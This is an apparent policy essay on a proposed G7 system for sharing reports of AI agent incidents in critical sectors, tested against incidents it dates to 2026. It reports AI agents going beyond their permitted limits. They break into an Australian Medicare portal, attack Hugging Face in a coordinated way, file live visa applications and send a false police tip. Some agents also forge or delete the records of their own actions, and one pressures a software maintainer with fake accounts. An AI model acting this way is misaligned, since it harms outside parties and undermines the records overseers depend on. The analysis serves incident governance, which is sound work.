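# A shared G7 mechanism for reporting AI agent incidents in critical sectors

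## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

A shared G7 mechanism for reporting AI agent incidents is a proposed arrangement through which the governments of the Group of Seven (G7) would tell one another when AI agents fail in sectors such as energy, health and finance. The G7 is an informal forum of seven industrialised democracies and the European Union. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems, with limited human direction. An agent incident is an event in which an agent's actions cause harm or break a limit its operator had set.

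Three scholars of international affairs proposed the mechanism in *Coordinating control* (Chan, Alden and Bjola, 2026). The proposal takes up two pages of *G7 France*, a volume of essays on the agenda of the G7 leaders' summit at Évian-les-Bains in June 2026. Kenddrick Chan heads the technology project at LSE IDEAS, the London School of Economics' foreign policy think tank, which Chris Alden directs. Corneliu Bjola leads a research group on digital diplomacy at Oxford.

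They compare the spread of agents to thousands of self-driving vehicles on roads without shared traffic rules, where one vehicle optimises for speed, another for safety and another for keeping its cargo intact. Each vehicle may work exactly as its maker intended, but accidents happen because of how the vehicles interact.

Chan and colleagues ask G7 leaders to commit to accepting each other's pre-deployment assessments (safety tests carried out before release) for high-risk uses of agents, such as autonomous cyber defence and military decision support. They also ask for "a shared reporting mechanism, specifically regarding agentic AI incidents in critical sectors". This mechanism would become the foundation of a joint early warning system and give governments situational awareness, which is a current, shared understanding of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to follow. An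 early warning is an alert that reaches people able to act on it before the harm reaches them.

The case for the reporting mechanism has four steps:

1. Agents act autonomously and in tandem with one another, and their most consequential uses cross borders. A group of agents that manages financial portfolios does not stop at a frontier.
2. The main danger is the instability that emerges when many such systems interact at scale. Faults in single systems matter much less.
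3. National rules cannot match a technology of this kind, however well governments write them. Chan and colleagues have in mind the US AI Action Plan, the testing work of the UK's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Act.
4. Governments therefore need to pool their reports of what goes wrong and build a warning system on them.

The two requests support each other more than the essay makes clear. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that tests before release can only cover failures that testers anticipate, while real use brings unforeseen behaviour, attacks and purposes. A government that accepts a foreign test in place of its own therefore has more reason to want reports when a system that passed the test goes wrong in use.

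Chan and colleagues do not specify the mechanism's design. They do not define an agentic AI incident, list the critical sectors, or name anyone to analyse the reports and issue the warnings. They also do not say what a report would contain, which office would send it, which would receive it, or how soon it would have to arrive. In the same volume, Nancy Scott, legal adviser to the G7 Research Group, suggests that leaders mandate "interoperable reporting frameworks" for high-risk AI, but she does not specify these details either.

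### Agents, developers and operators

An AI agent can buy a stock that a chatbot running on the same model could only recommend, because the agent has tools, the pieces of software through which a model reads from and acts on the outside world. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, sorts these into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something, such as by editing a file, sending an email or moving money. The study collected 177,436 tools that developers had published between November 2024 and February 2026, and estimated use from download counts for some of them. Over those sixteen months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total use. Software work accounted for 90% of downloads, so these figures describe programming far more than work in hospitals or power stations. High-stakes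 uses were a small share of the total, though tools for financial transactions were growing fast.

A term that covers one agent or many suits incident reporting better than "agentic AI", which can be read as excluding single agents. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* separates AI agents from agentic AI, which it says generally means several coordinated agents that divide a task among themselves and work on it for long periods. The paper summarises an expert group's work for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Chan and colleagues similarly describe systems that act in tandem. Read strictly, "agentic AI" would leave out a single agent that wipes a hospital's database, a case a health ministry would presumably want included.

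Either the developer or the operator could report such an event. The developer builds the AI model or the agent. The operator, which many papers call the deployer, runs the agent in its own service, as a hospital or a grid company might. Sometimes one company is both. When they are separate, the developer knows the model and may see the same fault at many customers, while the operator knows what the agent had permission to do and what broke as a result. Neither sees everything. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), an earlier proposal for agent incident reporting, describes a case in which an agent passes infectious code or instructions to a second agent, and the first agent's deployer does not observe what happens to the second. Traffic collisions differ in this respect, because both drivers at least know that they have collided.

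Chan and colleagues note that the law has not settled who is liable for harm that an autonomous agent causes. That uncertainty affects reporting, because a company that fears liability has a motive not to disclose incidents.

### Critical sectors

A critical sector is a part of the economy or government whose failure would endanger public safety or essential services. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* traces a similar definition in American law to a 2001 statute, which covers physical and virtual systems so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The US government has designated sixteen such sectors. NIST's *critical infrastructure sectors*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, lists energy, financial services, healthcare, dams, communications and emergency services among them,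 along with commercial facilities and critical manufacturing, which include many ordinary businesses. Chan and colleagues mention critical infrastructure, defence and health care as examples of high-risk sectors. The number of reports could differ greatly depending on whether the mechanism covered only those examples or the whole American list.

Governments also operate AI agents. In the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI*, published in September 2026, a working group of officials describes a shift from tools that answer questions to systems that work without step-by-step direction once a person has set the goal and boundaries. The officials share the view that these capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

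### What incident reporting is for

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes incident reporting systems as processes for collecting information about events that affect safety or rights. Its design framework has seven dimensions, the first of which is the policy goal. Sidhu and colleagues give the usual goals as finding causes, holding organisations to account and preventing repeat incidents.

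Another goal of reporting is to warn others. An investigator looking for causes can wait months for a full account, and a regulator seeking accountability needs names and evidence. Someone who has to warn other hospitals needs a few facts within hours, even if some of them are wrong. These goals can also conflict. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the US aviation regulator and which takes reports in confidence to encourage people to come forward. That confidentiality helps everyone learn from incidents but makes it harder to punish those responsible. Chan and colleagues choose warning as the goal when they ask for situational awareness, and much of the design follows from that choice.

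### The G7

The seven states are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026), the group has "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members". The presidency rotates each year, passing from France in 2026 to the United States in 2027, and the country that holds it organises the meetings and supplies the resources. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G7 Do?* explains that ministers and the leaders' envoys, known as sherpas, work out policy before each summit. According to the German Health Ministry's *The Group of Seven*, G7 decisions are not legally binding but carry political weight.

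A promise by G7 leaders cannot oblige a grid company to report anything, because only national or EU law can do that. The G7 also has no staff of its own to receive reports at any hour, and a mechanism that depended on the presidency would change hands every January. In their declaration of 29 May 2026, the G7's digital ministers noted a policy paper on agentic AI but did not set up an incident channel.

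The G7 looks better on coverage. Stein traced about half of tool use to the United States, about 20% to Western Europe and about 5% to China. These figures probably understate China's share because they come from a download site that mainly serves Western developers, but they suggest that G7 governments together could reach a large part of the world's agent use.

### Agents already at work

The best official evidence that AI agents have entered critical sectors is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), security guidance which says that agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors". The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) released it on 1 May together with the Australian agency, the US National Security Agency and the cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom,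 so agencies from three G7 states issued it. The guidance gives no count of deployments and names no operators, so readers have to trust the agencies on the extent of use. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a Bank of England speech, describes agents as transforming cyber risk, markets and payments, and calls on central banks to cooperate globally.

Most of the uses in the guidance are office work: agents approve purchases, write to suppliers, sort customers' requests, install software patches and update records. The agencies present each use as a scenario and describe how it could go wrong. They group the dangers under five headings.

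Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its task requires. In the agencies' scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments. Detection is delayed because the logs record this as normal activity by a trusted agent. Design and configuration risks have similar results. For example, a customer-service agent relies on stale permissions and a poorly vetted scheduling component, and an attacker who compromises that component uses it to reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

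Behaviour risks can arise without an outside attacker. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts, which follows the instruction but defeats its purpose. Structural risks arise from connections between agents. A small flaw can make a group of agents repeatedly replan and hand tasks to each other until the system strains. Some agents then produce false outputs, which others accept as true. Finally, there are accountability risks. If several agents together approve a wrong payment, fragmented logs may leave nobody able to tell which step caused the error, so the operator could report the incident but not explain it.

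In their guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is hard to reconcile with their remark that agents already support mission-critical work. They also want AI security handled within established cyber security frameworks instead of as a separate discipline. That counts against a new channel solely for AI, at least where an agent incident is also a cyber incident. The agencies agree with Chan and colleagues that information needs to be shared. They urge developers, governments and others to compile threat information together and improve situational awareness, but they do not propose a way for governments to exchange incident reports.

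The guidance only partly supports the claim that interaction is the main danger. The cascades it describes mostly spread through the connected agents and tools of one organisation, whereas Chan and colleagues fear what happens between systems that nobody coordinates. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes that wider problem in theory. It distinguishes miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, from conflict between agents with different goals, and adds collusion and destabilising dynamics such as feedback loops. But Stein, writing before the agent incidents of summer 2026, judged that structural risks were "mostly theoretical and have not yet materialised". The harms Stein cited were more ordinary. Agents had deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records because they had tools that allowed irreversible actions.

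The proposal can still be justified despite this, because a fault in one widely used agent can appear in several countries at once even if the copies never interact, and pooled reports would reveal it. If dangerous interactions do become common, pooling will matter even more, since each operator will have information only about its own part in them. The evidence does not justify a mechanism that covers only cascades and leaves out single faults.

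### Three questions of design

Suppose a water company in Italy uses an agent from an American developer and tells it to keep a control server running. The agent switches off security updates, as in the agencies' example, and an engineer discovers this three weeks later. Nobody is harmed. Utilities in France and Canada use the same agent.

Designing the mechanism means deciding what to collect, how to share reports and how to turn them into warnings. Someone has to decide whether an event without a victim counts, and what the company must record about it. The company's report must reach an Italian authority and then Paris, Ottawa and Washington, without giving attackers a list of unpatched water systems. Someone then has to notice that a report from Canada describes the same fault, and warn the French utility while its updates are still off and before anyone exploits the gap.

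## How governments learned of agent incidents in 2026

Chan and colleagues assume that governments cannot see agent failures in time. The incidents disclosed in 2026 mostly support this assumption, although borders explain less of the delay than the proposal suggests. In the best-documented case, an Australian government service received its first notice 83 days after an agent broke into it. For about 54 of those days, the developer had apparently not noticed the break-in either.

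### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 the American company OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One of the model's tasks was to use published statistics to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. The model had difficulty finding the figures, gained non-public access to the statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reprints much of the company's explanation.

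In November, the Australian government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that show the path of the notice almost hour by hour. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the sequence in Australian time. The agent broke in between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented the event internally by 12 August. At 2.42 am on 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for cyber security tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message during a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and began testing whether the weakness was real after the weekend.

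They confirmed it on 15 September. Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate the same day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian's reporting. The Directorate had led the international guidance on AI agents in May. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but Services Australia did not contact the company for details until 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public at a press conference in New York on 24 September, Australian time.

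Albanese dated the break-in to 18 June, the date in America at the time, so the press reported a delay of 84 days. It was already 19 June in Australia, which makes the delay 83 days in Australian time.

OpenAI has explained both parts of that delay. It found the activity only when it reviewed past training and testing after its agents attacked another company in July. The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI then waited to tell the agencies because it wanted to complete its investigation and give them a detailed account. The company now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, it wrote, "We are sorry and working to do better in the future."

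Australian Prime Minister Albanese said OpenAI took "way too long" to disclose the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He also spoke of "extreme concern" (Compton, 2026, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*). On 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*).

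The account was delayed so that it would be complete, but it was still inaccurate. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Its statement of 28 September lists credentials among what the model retrieved. A security team needs to know whether credentials were stolen so that it can replace them before somebody else uses them. A short, openly provisional notice in August would have served the agency better than a polished one in September that was wrong about the credentials.

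The wording of the email may also have slowed the response. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" and sent the message to an inbox for vulnerabilities. The agency treated the message as a vulnerability report and spent several days checking whether the flaw existed, although an intruder had already used it almost three months earlier.

OpenAI's agents had also reached three other Australian bodies in June. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Victorian Department of Health was notified on 10 September, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. These incidents were milder than the Medicare case. The agents retrieved survey totals from the Victorian department and system settings and logs from the crime bureau. At the health institute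 they tried and failed to get past access controls, and what they downloaded appears to have been public. Yet the agent had targeted the institute before turning to the Medicare portal, and the institute was notified last, on the day the Medicare case became news in Australia.

OpenAI has since restricted its research models' network access and expanded its monitoring. It has also promised a taskforce of local experts from outside the company, which is due to propose better rules for reporting such cases before the end of 2026. The Australian government set up its own taskforce and ordered a rapid review. Australia is not in the G7, so a members-only mechanism would have excluded the country with the clearest grievance that year.

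### The attack on Hugging Face

The incident that prompted OpenAI's review was far larger, and the public learned of it much sooner. In July OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises. It meant the agents to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 of them had instead set up a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. The attack began on 11 July and wound down the next day. Two of the three investigators work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

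Because of an error in the exercises, many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete, and they began looking for ways to trick the software that scored them. Early reports of OpenAI's disclosure, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, gave the motive as stealing solutions to the exercises. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. That correction took weeks of work, which is a reason to leave motive out of a first warning.

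The dates of detection and notification are harder to establish here than in Australia. By 23 July, Science Media Centre's *OpenAI agent hacks startup by itself* had collected experts' reactions to OpenAI's disclosure, so the public heard within twelve days of the start of the attack. The end of the attack does not show when OpenAI noticed it, because Wijk and colleagues did not know why so many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July. OpenAI notified authorities in the EU, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. The EU's AI Office later judged the company's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026).

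A fuller account followed on 26 August, 46 days after the attack began, when OpenAI published a 37-page report and the outside investigators published 91 pages (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The investigators had spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. OpenAI invited them back for the last visit because they had pointed out gaps in the data behind their second draft.

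The investigators' findings deserve more weight than a company's own account, with some reservations. OpenAI paid them no fee but gave them free computing credits, of which they used about $400,000 worth. It also set the scope, which left out earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation process. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the text, although the investigators state that, apart from the removals they mark, it took out nothing important to their conclusions. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts to read and gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also admit that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting in outside investigators, and that this affected some of their judgements in drafting and editing.

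The investigators also found that the agents had researched ways to forge, edit or delete the records of their own actions. In roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, the agents had succeeded in some places. All the forgery the investigators saw was on a small scale, but an official who receives a developer's report still cannot simply assume that the logs behind it are true.

The case also bears on Chan and colleagues' claim that the main danger lies in how agents interact. Stein judged such risks mostly theoretical before anyone had seen hundreds of agents divide up a project, assign one another tasks and attack an outside company. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. This supports Chan and colleagues' claim only in part, because all the agents belonged to one developer and ran in one set of tests. None of the other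 incidents described here is known to have involved cooperation on this scale.

### Tests that reached other people's systems

An outside laboratory was testing Gemini, Google's AI model, when the model hacked three companies. The laboratory's involvement complicates the question of who should report an incident to whom, since the laboratory, Google and the three companies could each have alerted a government. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Their wording implies that Google knew of the hack for most of that time, in which case the delay was mainly Google's choice.

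Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed a group of incidents on 9 October. Hoefer (2026) describes two of them in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. In one, Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there, in May and again in August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

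The repetition in August means that either nobody at Anthropic had noticed the May applications by then, or somebody had noticed and the fix did not work. Hoefer's account does not establish which.

In the other case, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia Police Department in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October. The police complained that Anthropic had taken about two months to notice the problem and tell them. A false tip is less serious than a break-in, but it took up an emergency service's attention, and the police had no way of knowing that a machine had written it. Anthropic called the impact of its incidents minimal and suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. The White House, however, said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately.

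A government body was in a position to know first in only one case. In July the UK AI Security Institute was testing an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and with its cyber safeguards turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute published its investigation in October and found that no harm had resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". GovAI's brief of 18 September mentions an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project, apparently this one, so some information was public before the institute's full account. Government testers, as well as companies, can cause incidents of this kind, and a mechanism that took reports only from developers and operators would have missed this one.

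### Late detection and late telling

The table gives the dates for each case. "Detection" is when the developer recorded or recognised the event, and "authorities" are national or EU bodies other than the victim.

| Case, sector and country | Event | Detection | Notice to victim | Notice to authorities | Publication | Delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and the Medicare statistics portal (health, Australia) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 15 September | 24 September | 54 days to detection, then 29 to notice; 97 from event to publication |
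| OpenAI and three other statistics bodies (health and justice, Australia) | June | Mid-August | 10, 18 and 24 September | Not stated | 28 September | About 7 to 11 weeks to detection, then 4 to 6 to notice |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face (AI industry, United States) | 11–12 July | Not stated | Not stated | EU notified, date not stated | By 23 July | At most 12 days from event to publication |
| Google's Gemini and three companies (sector and country not stated) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Nearly two months later | Nearly two months before Google told the public |
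| Anthropic and the visa forms (government, United States) | May and August | Not stated | Date not stated | Date not stated | 9 October | Four to five months from the first applications to publication |
| Anthropic and the Philadelphia police (emergency services, United States) | July | Late September | Early October | Not stated | 9 October | About 7 to 13 weeks to detection, then under 3 to notice |
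| UK AI Security Institute's test of an Anthropic model (software, country not stated) | July | Not stated | Not stated | Institute ran the test | October | Two to four months from event to full account |

Where the dates allow a comparison, late detection caused more of the delay than late notification. Detection took up about two thirds of the wait in the Medicare case and most of it in Philadelphia. This limits what the proposal can achieve, because governments can only share incidents that somebody has already noticed. If a rule had obliged OpenAI to notify Services Australia within three days of discovery, the email would have gone out by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did, but the agency would still have learned of the break-in 57 days after it happened. Shortening that delay further would require developers to watch their agents more closely while they run.

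Late notification was still a serious failure in Australia, and a rule could fix it with little burden. Between mid-August and mid-September, the people responsible for a government system were unaware of a weakness that OpenAI knew about. An attacker who found the same weakness in those weeks would have faced no extra defences. Late notification was probably a serious failure in the Gemini case too.

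Some of the delay also arose inside the Australian government. The email went unread for a day and a half. It took five days to reach the national cyber security agency and nine to reach the Prime Minister's office. These officials share a language and a chain of command, and an exchange among seven governments and the EU would add further steps. The text messages that Australia tabled show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to reveal it. Similar worries would presumably slow any official deciding whether to tell foreign governments.

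The attack on Hugging Face lasted one or two days, so a reporting rule that allows days for a first notice could not have warned the company during the attack. Even a rule that allowed hours would have depended on someone at OpenAI noticing at once. Such reports can still help the next target, or help the same developer avoid a repeat.

The dates of the 2026 incidents suggest how pooling reports might have helped. Three of the incidents began when an agent could not complete its task by the permitted route. A practice form failed to load in May, health statistics were hard to find in June, and many hacking exercises were impossible to solve in July. In each case, agents went beyond their limits instead of giving up. The incidents came from two rival developers, and outsiders could compare all three only after Anthropic's disclosure on 9 October. If both companies had detected and reported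 the May and June events promptly, a reader of both reports might have seen the pattern before 11 July and asked what other agents would do when a task stalled. Nobody can know whether OpenAI would then have run its July exercises differently. Still, this is the best support the year's incidents give for pooling reports, and it depends on prompt detection as much as on sharing.

### What the cases leave out

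These incidents came to light because someone chose to disclose them or happened to look. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent cases only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, companies that agents had breached, and government evaluators. It does not list reporting laws as a source, although several places already had them. OpenAI accounts for three rows of the table, partly because its agents did considerable damage and partly because the company searched its old records. A developer that never searched its records would have fewer known incidents but might be no safer.

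There are more cases than these. According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website*, reported that outside researchers had revealed further instances involving OpenAI's agents at about the time Albanese spoke. The cases in the table are too few and uneven for their delays to serve as averages. The delays could also be shorter than usual, since the table leaves out events that nobody has yet detected.

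The harm was also modest. Agents entered systems and took files, but the accounts describe no power cut, cancelled operation or failed payment, and Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data. Several victims belong to sectors that governments regard as critical, including health, emergency services and government itself. In those sectors, the agents reached peripheral systems, such as a statistics portal, a tip line and an application form, and essential services kept running.

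Every incident in the table also arose while a developer or an evaluator was training or testing a model. None involved an agent in use at a hospital, bank or grid company, although the proposal is mainly concerned with such agents. Failures also happen in ordinary use, as Stein's examples show. OpenAI could search its own runs and publish what it found, but a hospital whose agent corrupts a database may not realise that the agent was the cause. If it does, it has patients, insurers and regulators to worry about, and little reason to tell a utility in another country.

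## What would count as a reportable incident

A hospital manager who finds that an agent has gone wrong needs a rule for deciding, within hours and with few facts, whether to report it. Chan and colleagues ask for reports of "agentic AI incidents in critical sectors", which implies one test for the kind of event and another for the sector it concerns. A third test, for severity, is needed to exclude the small errors that anyone who runs agents sees every day.

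### The kind of event

The OECD's definitions are the natural place to start, because all seven G7 states belong to the organisation and one of its committees approved the text. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads directly or indirectly to harm. They list four kinds of harm:

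- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event, including a near miss, that could plausibly lead to any of these harms. Experts and officials spent over 18 months on the definitions, according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) later adopted both definitions as a basis for mandatory and voluntary reporting.

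Perset and Aranda also define a serious AI incident as one that involves, for example, a death or "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Because the disruption must be irreversible, an agent that cut off a city's water for a week would not clearly qualify if the supply then returned to normal. Each jurisdiction may also judge seriousness differently, so seven governments could adopt the same definition and still collect reports of different events.

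Under the OECD's definition and the one Wei and Heim use, an event is an incident only if it causes harm. An agent's escape from its limits is therefore at most a hazard if it does no damage. Hazards are too broad a category to make reportable, because almost any agent with more access than it needs could plausibly cause harm.

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published a definition of a "control incident" that does not require harm. It appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. "Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for advanced AI. The guidance defines a control incident as an event in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses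 to limit a task or keep it under human oversight. These limits can be implicit. The event counts whether it happens in development, testing or use, and whether or not it affects an outsider. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

The agencies distinguish control incidents, which an AI system causes, from cybersecurity incidents, which affect a computer system or its information. US law defines a cybersecurity incident roughly as an event that endangers such a system or its information without lawful authority, or that breaks the law or security rules. An agent that breaks into another company's servers causes both kinds of incident. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment, or opens a valve it should have left shut, may cause only a control incident.

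The agencies call an action uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. They do not define "significant". They list severity scores as future work and for now ask each organisation to set its own criteria, so two laboratories could classify the same event differently.

The table applies these definitions to four cases. The first two happened in 2026 and the others are hypothetical.

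| Case | OECD definitions | Control incident | Cybersecurity incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model under test files 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government site | Hazard at most, since nobody suffered clear harm | Yes | Doubtful, since the model compromised no system |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Incident | Yes | Yes, with Hugging Face as the target |
| A hospital's agent obeys instructions hidden in an email and sends patient records to a stranger | Incident | No, because an attacker directed the action | Yes |
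| Several companies' agents each behave as designed but together black out part of a power grid | Incident | No, because no agent broke its operator's limits | Probably not, because nobody acted without authority |

Hoefer also reads the visa case as a control incident. Even to classify it as a hazard under the OECD's definition, an official would have to imagine what might have followed, such as a flood of applications that stopped the department's work.

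The Hugging Face attack meets all the definitions, even though OpenAI had told its agents to practise hacking. "Uninstructed" must therefore refer to the specific act of attacking an outside company. If it referred to hacking in general, the attack would not count, although it was the largest control incident of the year.

The hospital case is an example of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read. NIST, NSA and CISA treat the agent's resulting actions as instructed, so prompt injection cannot be the primary cause of a control incident. Five months earlier, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of NIST workshop slides, had proposed a different division. It classed prompt injection as an attack on AI, and grouped malfunctions with deliberate misuse by criminals and states as "AI-induced incidents", which had to involve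 harm. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on the report from that workshop, covers attacks, misuse, malfunction and unintended actions together.

Excluding attacks would hamper a warning system, although it makes sense for researchers studying why agents exceed their limits on their own. If one hospital's agent is sending out patient records, other hospitals using the same agent need to know, whatever the cause. On the first day, the reporting hospital may not know whether anyone planted instructions. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) leave intent out of their criteria in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* because responders can rarely establish it when they first assess an event. They point out that the World Health Organization's rules apply to an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. A G7 definition should likewise depend on what an agent did,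 with the cause explained in the report, even though some attacks will then be reported to governments as both cyber incidents and agent incidents.

The power grid case is closest to what Chan and colleagues fear, and only the OECD's definition clearly covers it. Perset and Aranda state that interactions between AI systems, including agentic ones, can lead to incidents, and that small incidents can add up to a serious one.

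*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents under the EU's AI Act for assuming that one system causes each incident and that each incident is a single occurrence. The paper cites the German fuel market as a counterexample to the first assumption. Pricing algorithms there reacted to one another, and prices rose without any agreement between sellers. No algorithm had malfunctioned, so no company had a faulty system to report. The counterexample to the second assumption is the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to one another over many trades and shares lost nearly a trillion dollars in value within minutes.

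Fernández Ashman and colleagues also describe a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A state-linked group had split its attack into small tasks that each looked harmless to the AI agent carrying them out. They argue that the draft would not clearly have made this campaign reportable, because the harm came from the tasks combined. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, writes that the Act itself made the Hugging Face attack reportable, but raises a related worry that it may not cover future incidents.

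Fernández Ashman and colleagues are right about the draft's logic, but their evidence that AI agents already cause interaction failures is thin. The fuel and trading examples involve older kinds of automated software. Their energy industry example, a cascade of power cuts, is hypothetical and begins when somebody feeds false data into the system, so it is an attack as well as an interaction failure. Even so, a definition needs only a few extra words to cover interaction failures.

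Finding someone who can report these incidents is harder. In the grid case, each company sees its own agent working normally, while the grid operator sees a blackout and may know nothing about the agents. The organisation whose service failed should therefore be able to report if it reasonably suspects that agents were involved, without first identifying whose they were. Fernández Ashman and colleagues also ask for confidential channels for researchers, users and whistleblowers, who might notice a pattern that no single company can see.

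### The sector

G7 governments agree on a core set of critical sectors but disagree about which others to include. Energy, water, health, finance, transport, food, communications and government appear in some form on the American list of sixteen sectors, Canada's 2009 list of ten, and the British list. They also appear in the EU's 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities, which names eleven sectors and binds France, Germany and Italy. Japan's list includes most of the same sectors but divides them more finely, into entries such as airports, railways and credit cards.

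Whether other sectors count as critical depends on the country. The American list includes commercial facilities such as hotels and shopping centres. The British list and the EU directive include space, which is not a separate sector in the American or Canadian lists. Manufacturing is a separate sector in both North American lists but not in the directive. Perset and Aranda note that only some countries treat elections as critical infrastructure, so an agent that corrupted an electoral roll could trigger a report in one G7 state but not in another.

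The simplest remedy is to require every member to report incidents in the eight sectors that the lists share and let each member add others. Members would not have to rewrite their domestic lists, and a government that received no reports about hotels or satellites would know that the sender's list might not cover them.

A shared list does not settle whether an agent must run in a critical sector or whether its effects must reach one. A rule based only on where the agent ran would have excluded the break-in at the Medicare statistics portal, because the agent was working for an AI company, outside the health sector. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After-Action Report* (2024) describes a national cyber exercise in which simulated attacks on cloud computing configurations did the most harm in another sector, food and agriculture.

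A rule based only on where harm occurs would also miss relevant incidents. If a hospital's AI purchasing agent defrauded a furniture supplier, the harm would fall outside any critical sector, but other hospitals using the same agent would want to know. An incident should therefore be reportable if the agent works for an operator in a critical sector or if its actions reach a system or service in one.

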